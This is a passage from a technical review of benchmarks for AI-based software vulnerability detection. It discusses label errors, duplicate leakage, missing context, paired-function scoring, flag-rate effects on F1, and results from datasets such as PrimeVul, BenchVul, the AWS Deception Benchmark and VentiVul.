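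When a test set contains wrong labels, a detector can score higher by reproducing them. Zhang and Chen trained LineVul on the original BigVul labels, then tested it against both the original and the corrected labels. With the corrected labels, precision fell from 91% to 47% and F1 from 86% to 59%, while recall stayed at about 81%. Judging by the published precision figures, about seven in ten of the false alarms in the corrected test were functions that BigVul labels vulnerable but the audit had cleared, like the three in zstd. LineVul had learned to recognise the functions that BigVul's procedure labels vulnerable, only some of which contain flaws.

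Retraining on the corrected labels raised F1 for four of the five detectors tested on BigVul, but only one of the five still gained when the cleared functions were removed from the test set. Each result is from a single training run, so the benefit of cleaner training data is much less certain than the effect on the test scores.

### Copies and time order

Ding and colleagues also found that, ignoring differences in spacing, 18.9% of the vulnerable test functions in CVEfixes had an identical copy in the training set. The figures were 12.7% for BigVul, 3.3% for DiverseVul and 0.6% for Devign. Some of BigVul's copies had contradictory labels.

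The effect of duplicates on scores varies widely between datasets. Croft and colleagues trained LineVul and scored it with and without the test functions that had an exact or close copy in the training set under the same label. Removing these functions left the Matthews correlation at 0.83 on BigVul, but lowered it from 0.28 to 0.24 on Devign, from 0.91 to 0.81 on Juliet, and from 0.77 to 0.14 on D2A. D2A takes its labels from a static analyser's warnings, and each of its distinct functions had 57 duplicates on average.

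Near-copies are much more common than exact ones. When Ouchebara and Dupont split VulSpot's C and C++ functions at random, 57% of the vulnerable test functions had a near-duplicate in the training set, and half of all vulnerable test functions had their own repaired version there. The effect of these repaired versions is hard to predict because they have the opposite label. A model that relied on resemblance would get the vulnerable functions wrong, while one that had memorised the difference would get them right. Keeping all functions from one commit in the same set reduced the share with a near-duplicate to 16%, and removing any near-duplicate that crossed between the sets reduced it to zero.

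A random split mixes old and new code. It can also separate two functions that the same commit repaired in the same way, putting one in the training set and the other in the test set. For PrimeVul, Ding and colleagues sorted the commits by date and used the oldest 80% for training, the next 10% for validation and the newest 10% for testing, without dividing any commit between sets. Ouchebara and Dupont point out that near-duplicates can still appear in more than one of PrimeVul's sets, because Ding and colleagues removed only exact copies.

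Detectors do not seem to go out of date quickly on three real-code datasets. Croft and colleagues sorted each dataset by date, trained on the oldest 40%, and tested separately on each of the five newest tenths. They found no significant decline in performance as the gap between training and test code grew. The experiment did not measure how much detectors gain from training on future code.

### From 68% to 3%

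PrimeVul is best known for the finding that StarCoder2, a seven-billion-parameter model, scored an F1 of 68.26% on BigVul but 3.09% on PrimeVul after training on BigVul. When trained on PrimeVul, the same model scored 18.05% on that dataset, which is the fairer figure to compare with 68.26% when judging how well a model can do on each dataset. The other four models that Ding and colleagues trained followed the same pattern.

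| F1 | Trained and tested on BigVul | Trained on BigVul, tested on PrimeVul | Trained and tested on PrimeVul |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5 | 65% | 6% | 20% |
| CodeBERT | 63% | 4% | 21% |
| UniXcoder | 65% | 2% | 21% |
| StarCoder2 | 68% | 3% | 18% |
| CodeGen2.5 | 67% | 2% | 20% |

PrimeVul differs from BigVul in at least five ways. Its labels are more accurate, vulnerable functions are rarer, the exact copies are gone, the test functions are newer than the training ones, and the code comes from a wider range of projects. Ding and colleagues made all these changes together, so their experiment cannot show how much each one affected the results.

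Better labels, a lower share of vulnerable functions and the removal of exact copies probably do not explain the whole fall, even together. As calculated earlier, the lower share alone would reduce StarCoder2's 68% only to about 57%. Croft and colleagues saw no effect from duplicates in BigVul. Zhang and Chen's corrected BigVul has accurate labels and no exact copies, and the printed scores imply that about 2.9% of its test functions are vulnerable, almost the same share as in PrimeVul. Yet CodeT5, trained and tested on it, had an F1 of 70%, compared with 20% on PrimeVul. The two teams may have set up CodeT5 differently, but a gap of 50 points is hard to explain that way.

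The remaining possible causes of the low scores are the split by date, near-copies, and the choice of projects and safe functions. Projects are a plausible cause of the drop to 3%, because a model trained on BigVul is tested on projects in PrimeVul that it has never seen. Chen and colleagues tested 11 models on 95 projects kept out of training, and the best F1 was 12%, compared with 47% on a random split. Unseen projects are a weaker explanation for the scores of about 20%, since those models had trained on PrimeVul itself. Changing one factor at a time between the two datasets would settle the question, but nobody has done this yet.

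### Flaws missing from the record

PrimeVul's labeling rules make its "vulnerable" labels more accurate, but they don't find undiscovered flaws among the 228,800 functions labeled safe. Suppose a detector raises 100 alarms. Five match known CVEs, ten are real flaws that nobody has reported, and 85 are false. The benchmark counts the ten unreported flaws as false alarms, so the measured precision is 5%, while the true precision is 15%.

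Undiscovered flaws can also cause two detectors to be ranked in the wrong order. If a second detector also raises 100 alarms, of which eight match known CVEs and two point to unreported flaws, its measured precision is 8% and its true precision is 10%. Its measured precision is higher than the first detector's, but its true precision is lower. A detector trained on past CVEs might well behave like this, because it has learned from the kinds of flaw that people have already found.

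Recall is more robust to unreported flaws, but only if the detector finds them at the same rate as known ones. If the project has 10 known flaws and the first detector finds five, its measured recall is 50%. If there are also 20 unreported flaws and the detector finds 10 of them, its true recall is 15 out of 30, which is also 50%. If it finds only two of the 20, its true recall is 23%, but its measured recall is still 50%.

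The example's ratio of two unreported flaws to every known one is plausible. Croft and colleagues cite their earlier study, which found at least twice as many latent vulnerabilities as known ones in its dataset. BigVul, like ReVeal, labels some functions both safe and vulnerable. About 0.1% of its entries conflict in this way, but these are only the latent flaws that somebody later found. Combining datasets exposes more conflicts. Zhang and Chen compared their three datasets, ignoring comments and spacing, and found that 10% of the distinct functions labelled vulnerable also appeared with a safe label. Not all of these are latent flaws, because wrong "vulnerable" labels cause the same conflict.

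### Whether one function is enough to judge

Even if every label in a dataset is correct, the code given to the detector may not contain enough information to decide whether it is vulnerable. Risse and colleagues surveyed 81 papers from leading conferences and journals between 2020 and 2024 and found that 88% had the detector judge a function in isolation, a task they argue is ill-defined.

One example is CVE-2021-29599, a vulnerability in a function from TensorFlow Lite, Google's machine-learning library for small devices. The function divides by `num_splits`, which it receives from its caller, and the program crashes if that value is zero. The callers determine whether it can be zero, but the dataset does not include them.

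The two researchers inspected 300 functions labelled vulnerable and found that 151 of them were vulnerable. They judged that none of these 151 flaws could be identified from the function alone. Across the datasets, 43% to 52% of the flaws depended on what another function does, and 40% to 47% depended on the arguments passed in. The rest depended on type declarations, global variables, macros, or the environment the program runs in.

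They also examined 90 functions labelled safe, and for 82 of them they could invent a reasonable program in which the function would be vulnerable. In their view, a function's text alone is therefore not enough to show that it is vulnerable or that it is safe.

If so, it is odd that detectors score as high as 96% F1 on BigVul. Risse and colleagues suspected that models use clues that correlate with the label without causing it. To test this, they trained a simple classifier, made up of many small decision trees, using only how often each word appeared in a function and not the order of the words. Training and testing took 30 minutes on a laptop.

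| | Best published detector | Word counts only | Flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul (F1) | 96% | 86% | 9% |
| Devign (F1) | 68% | 62% | 65% |
| Devign (accuracy) | 68% | 63% | 48% |
| DiverseVul (F1) | 48% | 11% | 10% |

The last column follows from the share of vulnerable functions in each dataset. BigVul is the strongest evidence, because an F1 of 86% from word counts is far above what flagging everything would give. The F1 scores on Devign mean little, since the classifier's 62% is below the F1 from flagging everything and the best detector is only three points above that baseline. Accuracy on Devign does show that word counts carry some information about the label. On DiverseVul, the classifier did no better than flagging everything, so the published detector must have used something that word counts do not capture.

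Risse and colleagues showed that such clues exist and are enough for a high score on BigVul, but they acknowledge that they did not prove that the published detectors rely on them. The clues could also help explain why CodeT5 kept an F1 of 70% on BigVul after Zhang and Chen corrected the dataset's labels, though neither team tested this.

Missing context limits how accurate a function-level detector can be, but it does not make the detector's scores meaningless, because a function can offer good evidence even when it is impossible to judge with certainty. By the standard of the 151 cases, `save_name`, the example at the start, would need more context, because its callers might limit the length. A reviewer would still rank it as more likely to be vulnerable than a function that only adds two numbers, and would often be right. Detectors that output a probability can rank functions in the same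 way. The 82 invented programs show that a vulnerable setting is conceivable for most safe functions, but not how often such settings occur in practice.

The limit is probably lower in some datasets than in others. Nong and colleagues cite a finding that, in one large benchmark built from patches, roughly one CVE in six has a label that cannot be recovered reliably from the supplied code, a far smaller share than all 151. The amount of code each benchmark supplies and how strictly each team defined "recoverable" could both account for the difference.

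### Datasets that supply the context

Several later datasets include code from outside the function. ReposVul and VulEval add the function's callers and the functions it calls. *SecVulEval* (2025) uses the five kinds of context that Risse and colleagues identified, and has a language model find the relevant code. VulSpot automatically extracts called functions, types, macros and global variables. It does not include callers, so it would not help with the 40% to 47% of flaws that depend on the function's arguments.

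Including the code of called functions can change a model's answer. *VULPO* (2025) gives the example of CVE-2025-21982 in the Linux kernel, where a function uses a pointer returned by `devm_kasprintf` without checking it. The pointer can be null if memory runs out, but the calling function's code doesn't show this. Qwen3-4B, a small language model, consistently classified such code as safe until it was also given the code of `devm_kasprintf` and of the function that `devm_kasprintf` calls.

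*Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (2025) concludes that earlier tests underestimated language models by withholding context. With context supplied, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 reached an F1 of 60% and an accuracy of 67%, and smaller models had an accuracy of about 60%. F1 was around 70% for common types of flaw and lower for rare ones. These models do better than chance, but about a third of DeepSeek-R1's answers were still wrong, so missing context does not explain all of its errors.

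*ChainVul* (2026) traced the chain of operations that leads to each flaw and gave models the code along that chain. On flaws that extend beyond the patched code, F1 was 7.5% to 13.0% higher than with code selected from the patch alone. Nearly all the models did better still on flaws that did not extend beyond it, which suggests that some vulnerabilities are easier to judge locally than others. Users would probably see at most this gain, because the researchers knew the root cause when they chose the context, while a team scanning new code has to guess which of thousands of functions matter.

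Badly chosen context can cancel the benefit of adding it. *Beyond Function-Level Analysis* shows that two flaws from PrimeVul depend on code outside the function, even though each fix changed only that function, and reports that simply adding surrounding code does not solve the problem. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) notes that models can ignore extra context and that irrelevant context can make them perform worse. Risse and colleagues add that context alone will not make a benchmark valid, because a model may still ignore it and score well using the same superficial clues.

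*LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) also works with single functions, but its tool, Creed, lists possible flaws and the conditions under which an attacker could exploit each one. For the TensorFlow Lite function, a correct finding would be that it crashes if a caller passes zero splits. Creed therefore avoids giving a verdict that the function alone cannot support, though someone still has to check whether any caller can pass zero. The researchers score Creed by recall, the share of known vulnerabilities that match at least one of its findings. Recall alone does not penalise a tool for listing many conditions that never arise.

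## What balanced tests measure well

Researchers who distrust labels mined from fix commits can build a smaller test themselves. With a few thousand samples, they can check each label by hand, include flaw types that are rare in public data, and choose safe samples that differ from the vulnerable ones only in the flaw. Because they decide how many samples are vulnerable, the test can't show how common flaws are, but for narrower questions it can work better than a scan of a whole project.

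Vulnerable functions in real projects tend to differ from other functions in length, subject and vocabulary, and the word-count classifier of Risse and colleagues scored well on BigVul by using such differences. A vulnerable function and its repaired version share nearly all of these features. If a detector flags the vulnerable version and clears the repaired one, the difference must be due to the repair or to chance.

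The same control lets researchers vary something other than the code. For *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) wrote a static analyser that lists the safety checks protecting each sensitive operation in a function. They gave language models 916 pairs of functions from PrimeVul, along with notes from the analyser, some of which were false. False assurances reported that a missing check existed, and false alarms reported that an existing check was missing. Compared with true notes about the same operations, false assurances cut the share of vulnerable functions detected by up to 19 percentage points, while false alarms never lowered accuracy significantly. The code was the same in every condition, so the notes must account for the difference.

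### Four outcomes for each pair

In a paired test, the detector classifies the vulnerable function and its repaired version separately, which allows four outcomes. The last column gives the chance of each outcome for a null model that ignores the code and flags each function with probability q.

| Outcome | Vulnerable version | Repaired version | Null model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Flagged | Cleared | q(1 − q) |
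| Both flagged | Flagged | Flagged | q² |
| Both cleared | Cleared | Cleared | (1 − q)² |
| Reversed | Cleared | Flagged | q(1 − q) |

The null model gets a pair right if it flags the vulnerable version, with probability q, and clears the repaired one, with probability 1 − q. The chance of doing both peaks at 25% when q is 50%, and falls to 9% when q is 10% or 90%.

A detector can also fail without guessing. For example, one that flags any function that calls `memcpy`, ignoring length checks, would flag `save_name`, the example at the start, both before and after the repair. An engineer who had fixed the flaw would keep getting the warning. The detector would flag both functions in every such pair, so it would have no correct pairs and no reversed ones, but its F1 on those functions would be 67%.

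The share of correct pairs is hard to interpret alone, because guessing can produce 25% and always giving the same answer produces 0%. The net score, which is the share of correct pairs minus the share of reversed pairs, is zero in both cases. It equals recall minus the false positive rate (r − f), because recall is the share of correct pairs plus the share with both versions flagged, and the false positive rate is the share of reversed pairs plus the share with both flagged. Chicco and colleagues recommend this measure for comparisons between datasets. Accuracy on a set of pairs is 50% plus half the net score.

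In the best-known early result, from 2024, Ding and colleagues tested GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, on 564 pairs from PrimeVul. It got 5.1% of the pairs right with two worked examples in the prompt and 12.9% with a prompt to reason step by step. Their random guesser got 22.7%, and they concluded that GPT-4 did no better than chance. But GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning had 73 correct pairs and only 47 reversed ones, whereas the guesser had slightly more reversed than correct. A detector unable to tell the versions apart would produce a split this uneven only about 2% of the time, so GPT-4 could distinguish them slightly better than chance. Its share of correct pairs was below the guesser's because it gave both versions the same answer in 79% of pairs.

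### F1 and the flag rate

In *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (September 2026), Cichoń and Dmitruk compared these scores on a larger scale. They used five public sets of pairs (PrimeVul, VulnPatchPairs, PairVul, JitVul and SecLLMHolmes) and a sixth pooled from PrimeVul, other CVE fixes and a collection of reproduced flaws. The pooled set has 5,705 pairs of C and C++ functions, of which 1,541 have a flaw confirmed by running the code.

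They tested seven models through commercial interfaces on up to 200 pairs from each public set and 1,000 pairs from the pooled set. They also ran 61 open models, with 1.5 to 36 billion parameters, on the same 1,000 pairs. Every model had to begin its answer with a fixed verdict line, and the majority of three answers counted. The table gives the first seven models' results on the pooled set, in per cent.

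| Model | Correct | Both flagged | Both cleared | Reversed | Net score | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 25.4 | 53.0 | 17.9 | 3.7 | 21.7 | 66.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7 | 53.3 | 27.1 | 1.9 | 15.8 | 62.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17.3 | 67.0 | 10.0 | 4.7 | 12.6 | 66.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.7 | 44.3 | 23.7 | 11.2 | 9.5 | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.1 | 81.9 | 5.1 | 1.9 | 9.2 | 67.2 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 10.2 | 41.1 | 45.3 | 3.4 | 6.8 | 52.4 |
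| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8.2 | 67.4 | 18.8 | 5.6 | 2.6 | 60.8 |

GPT-5.2 has the highest F1, half a point above the score for flagging everything, and it flagged both versions in 82% of the pairs. Across all 42 combinations of model and pair set, F1 had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the share of pairs with both versions flagged, and 0.16 (95% interval −0.16 to 0.46) with the share of correct pairs.

On balanced data, F1 equals recall divided by the sum of the flag rate and one half. When a model barely separates the two versions, its recall nearly equals its flag rate, so F1 rises with the flag rate and reflects little else.

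The paper's title goes further than this evidence, which concerns only F1. Accuracy is also a function-level score, and on pairs it is the net score on another scale. Calculated from the table, accuracy would be about 61% for Grok 4.3 and 55% for GPT-5.2, the same order as their net scores. Accuracy on balanced data therefore does not reward a high flag rate as F1 does.

For 37 of the 68 models, the net score was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Their flag rates ranged from 3% to 100%. Most of these models were not guessing at random, because 64 of the 68 gave both versions of a function the same answer more often than independent guesses would. Something in the shared text, such as the kind of operation the function performs, evidently determines most of the answers. Training for security work did not help, as seven models tuned for it had net scores between −3 and +4 points. The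 best open model, with 27 billion parameters, matched Grok 4.3.

Other tests gave similar results. *Calibration Without Comprehension* (Zibaeirad and Vieira, 2026) compared each model's accuracy on vulnerable code with its accuracy on repaired code in 417 pairs from the Linux kernel. The differences ranged from −85.5 to +94.8 points, equivalent to flagging between about 7% and 97% of all functions. Overall accuracy did not reveal these opposite biases because it was close to 50% for every model, with a best score of 52.1%. In *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026), four commercial models flagged between 60% and 69% of the samples in a function-level test.

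### How much the test procedure matters

Published scores for similar models differ widely. Cichoń and Dmitruk changed one element of the test at a time to find out how much of this variation comes from the way researchers run it.

| Change | Difference, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Report F1 instead of the share of correct pairs | +29 to +59 |
| Have a language model read the verdict from the full answer | median +0.1, range −11 to +17 |
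| Let GPT-5.2 write 32,768 tokens instead of 1,024 | +2.2 (95% interval −2.2 to +6.7) |
| Use another of the seven models on the same pairs | up to 7 to 18, depending on the pairs |
| Use another set of pairs with the same model | up to 5 to 16, depending on the model |

The first row compares two different scales, so the size of the difference matters less than the change in ranking described above. In the second row, some models differ greatly from the median. One open model, a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with its tendency to refuse requests removed, began its answers with "vulnerable" for both versions of 99% of the pairs. Scored on that opening verdict, it got 0.6% of pairs right. When other language models judged its conclusion from the whole analysis, the figure rose to between 16% and 18%.

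The evidence on output length comes from only one model and 90 pairs, but short limits clearly leave some answers without a verdict. At 1,024 tokens, the limit in PrimeVul's released configuration, GPT-5.2 gave no verdict in 19% of its answers. Even at 4,096 tokens, DeepSeek-R1 gave none in 11% of its answers.

The paired tests are too small to distinguish similar models. With 200 pairs, the share of correct pairs has a margin of error of about five percentage points. When Cichoń and Dmitruk ranked the seven models on each set and compared adjacent models, only 3 of the 36 differences were larger than chance could explain.

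### Why low pair scores are hard to interpret

Even a perfect detector would not get every pair right. Where the label is wrong and neither version has a flaw, it would correctly clear both, and the test would count this as a failure. In the audits described earlier, only 36% of the labels in VulnPatchPairs were right, so a perfect detector would get roughly 36% of its pairs. On PrimeVul, the limit would be near 90%. Missing context lowers both limits further. Cichoń and Dmitruk did not measure how well people do on the same pairs, so it is hard to know how far the models are below the achievable score.

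The models' activations, the numbers they compute while processing a text, contain more information than their verdicts. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a linear probe, on these activations. Across 67 models, the median probe rated the vulnerable version as more suspicious in 78% of 564 pairs whose versions were almost equal in length. A classifier using word frequencies reached 64%. The verdicts of the six models compared most closely scored 50% to 57% on the same kind of ranking, taken over all 1,000 pairs.

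But the probe mainly detects added code. On the 125 pairs where the repair shortened the function, its median was 55%, not much better than chance. Repairs usually add a check, and the repaired version was longer in 87.5% of the pairs, so the flaw is not quite the only difference between the two versions. A trained detector could learn that functions with many checks are usually safe and score well on pairs without determining whether the checks are sufficient.

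Guessing gives a net score of zero at any flag rate, but a detector that flags nearly everything cannot have a high net score, because it clears too few repaired functions. GPT-5.2 flagged 88% of the pooled set, so its net score could not have exceeded about 23 points, however well it ranked the functions. All the models had the same prompt, and Cichoń and Dmitruk acknowledge that they did not measure the effect of its wording. A more demanding prompt might have lowered GPT-5.2's flag rate and raised its net score.

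### Equal weight for rare weakness types

A random sample of known vulnerabilities consists mostly of the common types. In the seven public datasets that Li and colleagues merged for BenchVul, only 21 samples involved hard-coded credentials, which are passwords or keys written into the source code. A detector could miss all 21 with almost no effect on its overall recall, though a single hard-coded password can let an attacker into a system.

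BenchVul avoids this with 50 pairs for each of MITRE's 25 most dangerous weakness types. Li and colleagues started with 304,726 pairs from the public datasets, removed duplicates and had a language model discard changes unrelated to security. One researcher then checked the remaining pairs by hand and kept only real flaws that a reader can recognise from the function alone.

For vulnerability types with too few real examples, four language-model agents produced new ones. The first invented an application and a way to attack it, the second wrote the vulnerable code, the third found and repaired the flaw, and the fourth checked both versions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did the writing and GPT-4o checked the results, and the samples then went through the same manual review. Only 21 real vulnerable functions existed for hard-coded credentials, so at least 29 of the 50 must have been generated. The agent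 that repaired the code also explained each change in comments, which reveal the safe version unless someone removes them before testing.

Seven other researchers reviewed 275 of the pairs and judged 253 of them (92%) correct. The 95% interval runs from about 88% to 95%, so BenchVul's labels are roughly as accurate as PrimeVul's. The first researcher had approved all 22 of the rejected pairs.

Li and colleagues then trained UniXcoder on each public dataset and on TitanVul, a set of 38,863 vulnerable functions and their repairs that they had filtered with language models. They tested each trained model on held-out samples from its training dataset and on BenchVul. The table uses BenchVul's 230 pairs in C and C++, and the false positive rate is calculated from precision and recall.

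| Training data | Accuracy on own dataset | Accuracy on BenchVul | Recall | False positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 78% | 55% | 99% | 88% | 69% |
| CVEfixes | 71% | 62% | 64% | 39% | 63% |
| VulnPatchPairs | 60% | 52% | 65% | 61% | 57% |
| DiverseVul | 59% | 70% | 81% | 42% | 73% |
| PrimeVul | 55% | 71% | 82% | 40% | 74% |
| TitanVul | 58% | 73% | 56% | 10% | 67% |

Both tests are balanced, so prevalence did not cause these changes. The model trained on BigVul fell furthest because it flagged nearly everything in BenchVul, including 88% of the repaired functions. It still has a higher F1 than the model trained on TitanVul, which flagged only 10% of the repaired functions. Li and colleagues therefore use accuracy as their main score.

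Models trained on DiverseVul, PrimeVul and TitanVul did better on BenchVul than on held-out samples from their own datasets. Li and colleagues take this as a sign of good training data. BenchVul may also be easier, since it contains only flaws visible within one function, and language models wrote some of them. Language models also filtered both TitanVul and BenchVul, so the two may be biased toward the same kind of example. Comparing training sets is therefore more informative than looking at the scores alone. A model trained on all the public datasets combined scored 65% on all of BenchVul, while one trained on TitanVul, which Li and colleagues drew from the same sources, scored 77%, so filtering helped more than volume.

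The equal counts make it possible to see where a detector is weak. The model trained on TitanVul correctly classified 93% of the samples involving SQL injection, where an attacker's input becomes part of a database query, but only 58% of those involving the use of memory that the program had already released. With 100 functions per type, each figure has a margin of error of up to about ten points, too wide to rank types with similar scores. When Li and colleagues added 100 generated vulnerable examples of each type to the training data, accuracy on hard-coded credentials rose from 60% to 83%, though most of the test samples for that type are also generated.

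### Safe code that looks dangerous

Repaired functions make hard safe samples. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing company, extended this idea in its Deception Benchmark, released in September 2026 (Pogorelec, 2026, *AWS puts AI vulnerability detection to the test*). The benchmark's safe samples contain a pattern that usually indicates a flaw, together with something that blocks the attack (AWS, *The state of AI for security*). For example, a web application may put user input into a database query, but in a form that the database cannot execute as a command.

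The benchmark has 14,822 samples in 16 programming languages, of which 9,695 count towards the score. In 6,988 of these, a small change in the code separates the vulnerable version from the safe one. In the other 2,707, the code is the same but its surroundings differ. For instance, a network rule might stop the program from reaching the server an attacker wants to target through it. The remaining 5,127 samples are mixed in but not scored, and AWS keeps the labels private so that developers cannot train on them.

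AWS generated every sample for the benchmark. It tested each one on leading models and discarded or made harder those that the models easily got right. Several reviewers then checked each label without seeing one another's verdicts. AWS moved samples still in dispute to the unscored group instead of relabeling them. People checked 100 randomly chosen scored samples and found no errors, which by the rule of three is compatible with an error rate of up to about 3%.

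AWS tested 12 models from five companies with two prompts, giving each model a single attempt per sample. In the direct prompt, AWS asks whether the code is vulnerable. In the other, which it calls "proof-of-exploit", it requires evidence that an attack would work. About half the samples are vulnerable.

| Model | False positive rate, direct | Recall, direct | False positive rate, proof-of-exploit | Recall, proof-of-exploit |
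|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93% | 99% | 59% | 77% |
| GPT-5.5 | 88% | 99% | 64% | 88% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81% | 99% | 10% | 66% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 42% | 95% | 25% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96% | 100% | 33% | 84% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86% | 99% | 32% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 100% | 43% | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75% | 98% | 32% | 81% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92% | 100% | 22% | 74% |
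| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 99% | 10% | 56% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 89% | 99% | 45% | 85% |
| Mistral Large | 99% | 100% | 49% | 79% |

With the direct prompt, every model except Claude Opus 5 flagged at least three quarters of the safe samples. AWS's minimum for production use is a false positive rate and a miss rate both below 10%, and no model met it with either prompt. The models did worse on samples where the protection lies in the code's surroundings.

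The prompt made a large difference. For Claude Opus 4.8, recall minus the false positive rate was 4 points with the direct prompt and 51 with the proof-of-exploit prompt. The first score was low because the model flagged almost everything, not because it was unable to tell the samples apart. This makes it more likely that some of the low net scores of Cichoń and Dmitruk, who used a single prompt, partly reflect a poorly placed threshold.

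AWS's sample selection also lowers the scores. Any model that AWS used to filter out easy samples is at a disadvantage, because the samples it got right were the most likely to be removed. The absolute scores therefore measure how models do on code chosen to mislead them. This is a demanding test of whether a model notices a protection, and the newer Claude Opus 5 did far better on it with the direct prompt than its predecessors. The list does not include GPT-6 Astra, a later OpenAI model that AWS mentions in the same post.

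### The number of alarms in a real project

None of these tests can show how many false alarms a security team would face. The formula given earlier requires the false positive rate on the team's own code, and a rate measured on repaired or deliberately deceptive functions is a poor substitute.

Suppose a project has 12,700 safe functions, and a detector flags 25% of those that look dangerous, as Claude Opus 5 did with the proof-of-exploit prompt. Suppose it also flags 0.5% of the rest. It would then raise about 95 false alarms if 1% of the functions look dangerous, and about 375 if 10% do. Applying the 25% rate to every function would predict 3,175. The benchmark measures the 25% rate, but not the share of functions that look dangerous or the rate at which the detector flags the rest, both of which depend on the project.

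GPT-5.4 flagged 81% of AWS's safe samples as vulnerable with the direct prompt, but in the project-scale study described earlier, the coding agent Codex, running the same model, raised two false alarms in about nine million lines of C and C++. The difference comes from the procedure as well as the code, because Codex could inspect the rest of the project and choose what to report, while AWS allowed one answer per sample and no tools. AWS argues that repeated attempts cannot make up for a model's lack of understanding. That may be true of samples selected to be deceptive, but a team deciding whether to adopt the agent would learn more from its project-scale result than from the model's result on AWS's samples.

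## Recent vulnerabilities in Linux and Chromium

AWS generated the code in its benchmark, and many other paired tests use fixes that were public long before the tested models were trained. Lu and Lagaisse of KU Leuven wanted real code that the models were unlikely to have seen. Their benchmark, VentiVul, covers 200 CVEs disclosed from May 2025 onwards, 100 in the Linux kernel and 100 in Chromium. The *Journal of Systems and Software* has accepted the study.

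### How Lu and Lagaisse collected the samples

In the first version of the study, which Lu and Lagaisse posted in December 2025, VentiVul had 20 CVEs, all from Linux. They read every Linux-related CVE report from May 2025 and dropped those without a fix commit, those whose commit message did not clearly describe a security-related change, and those about old issues. For each remaining CVE, they extracted the changed functions from before and after the fix and matched them by hand.

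The later version has ten times as many CVEs and 263 pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions. The published percentages are consistent with 147 pairs from Chromium and 116 from Linux. Lu and Lagaisse also extracted the other functions in the affected files, for a total of 13,326, of which about 2% are vulnerable. They checked the pairs by hand but presumed the remaining functions safe.

Few projects could supply such a test. A small one might take decades to accumulate 100 CVEs. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *CVEs* page, the kernel's developers normally assign a CVE number only once a fix exists, and they track it by the identifier of the fix commit. A researcher can therefore trace a recent Linux CVE to the exact lines that changed. Chromium has a steady supply of new flaws, and a single Chrome release in October 2026 fixed 353 of them (Arghire, *Memory Bugs Account for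 Most of Chrome's 353 New Security Fixes*, 2026).

### Two settings and two new measures

In the Whole-File setting, the detector judges every function in the affected files, and Lu and Lagaisse report accuracy, precision, recall and F1. In the Function-Pair setting, it judges only the vulnerable functions and their repaired versions. There they use two other measures:

CVE Detection Rate (CDR) = CVEs with at least one vulnerable function flagged / all CVEs

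Patch Pair Accuracy (PACC) = pairs with the vulnerable version flagged and the repaired version cleared / all pairs

PACC is the share of correct pairs from the previous section. CDR is a more lenient form of recall, because a CVE counts as detected if the detector flags any one of the functions its fix changes. If a fix changes four functions, a detector that flags each independently with a probability of 50% detects the CVE 94% of the time. The difference between CDR and recall is modest in VentiVul, which has only 263 vulnerable functions for 200 CVEs. LineVul trained on ICVul flagged 65% of the vulnerable functions and detected 73% of the CVEs.

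CDR takes no account of false alarms, so a detector that flags everything gets 100%. Its PACC is 0%.

### The trained detectors

Lu and Lagaisse trained ReVeal and LineVul separately on Juliet, Devign, BigVul and ICVul to compare them across those datasets. They then ran the eight resulting detectors on VentiVul without further training. The table gives the results in per cent, with false positive rates calculated from the reported accuracy and recall.

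| Detector (training data) | Recall | False positive rate | F1 | CDR | PACC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReVeal (Juliet) | 62 | 54 | 4.0 | 63 | 4.6 |
| ReVeal (Devign) | 99 | 90 | 3.9 | 99 | 0.8 |
| ReVeal (BigVul) | 24 | 8 | 8.7 | 27 | 5.3 |
| ReVeal (ICVul) | 94 | 95 | 3.5 | 95 | 0 |
| LineVul (Juliet) | 81 | 71 | 4.4 | 82 | 1.5 |
| LineVul (Devign) | 100 | 99 | 3.9 | 100 | 0 |
| LineVul (BigVul) | 35 | 18 | 6.9 | 38 | 2.3 |
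| LineVul (ICVul) | 65 | 58 | 4.3 | 73 | 5.3 |
| Flagging everything | 100 | 100 | 3.9 | 100 | 0 |

Six of the eight detectors have an F1 between 3.5% and 4.4%, about what a detector would score by flagging every function at this prevalence. LineVul trained on Devign found every CVE because it flagged nearly every function. CDR alone would rank it as the best detector in the study, even though it did not distinguish the functions in any pair.

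The two detectors trained on BigVul were more selective. ReVeal flagged 24% of the vulnerable functions and 8% of the others, so a warning from it roughly triples the odds that a function is vulnerable. It has some ability to detect flaws, but too little for practical use, because it missed three quarters of the vulnerable functions and raised 18 false alarms for each one it found.

LineVul trained on Juliet flagged 214 of the 263 vulnerable functions, and it also flagged the repaired versions of 210 of those. LineVul trained on ICVul flagged 171 and also flagged the repaired versions of 157. The counts of 210 and 157 are the number of vulnerable functions flagged minus the number of correct pairs.

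The eight detectors were not all tested on the same functions. ReVeal has to convert each function into a graph, and Lu and Lagaisse note that some preparation steps exclude functions they cannot convert. Judging by the published percentages, ReVeal seems to have lost about half of the test set this way. Its CDR on Chromium was 92.86% after training on Devign and 64.29% after training on Juliet, which fit 13 and 9 CVEs out of 14. Its rates on Linux fit a total of 97 CVEs. Its PACC scores imply 131 pairs, only 18 of them from Chromium.

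ReVeal's results are therefore mostly on Linux, while LineVul's cover both projects about equally. The gap between ReVeal's best F1 of 8.7% and LineVul's 6.9% could come from the detectors or from the code they were tested on. The baseline also differs slightly, as flagging everything in ReVeal's smaller set (about 7,300 functions, estimated from the scores) would give an F1 of 3.5%.

### The language models

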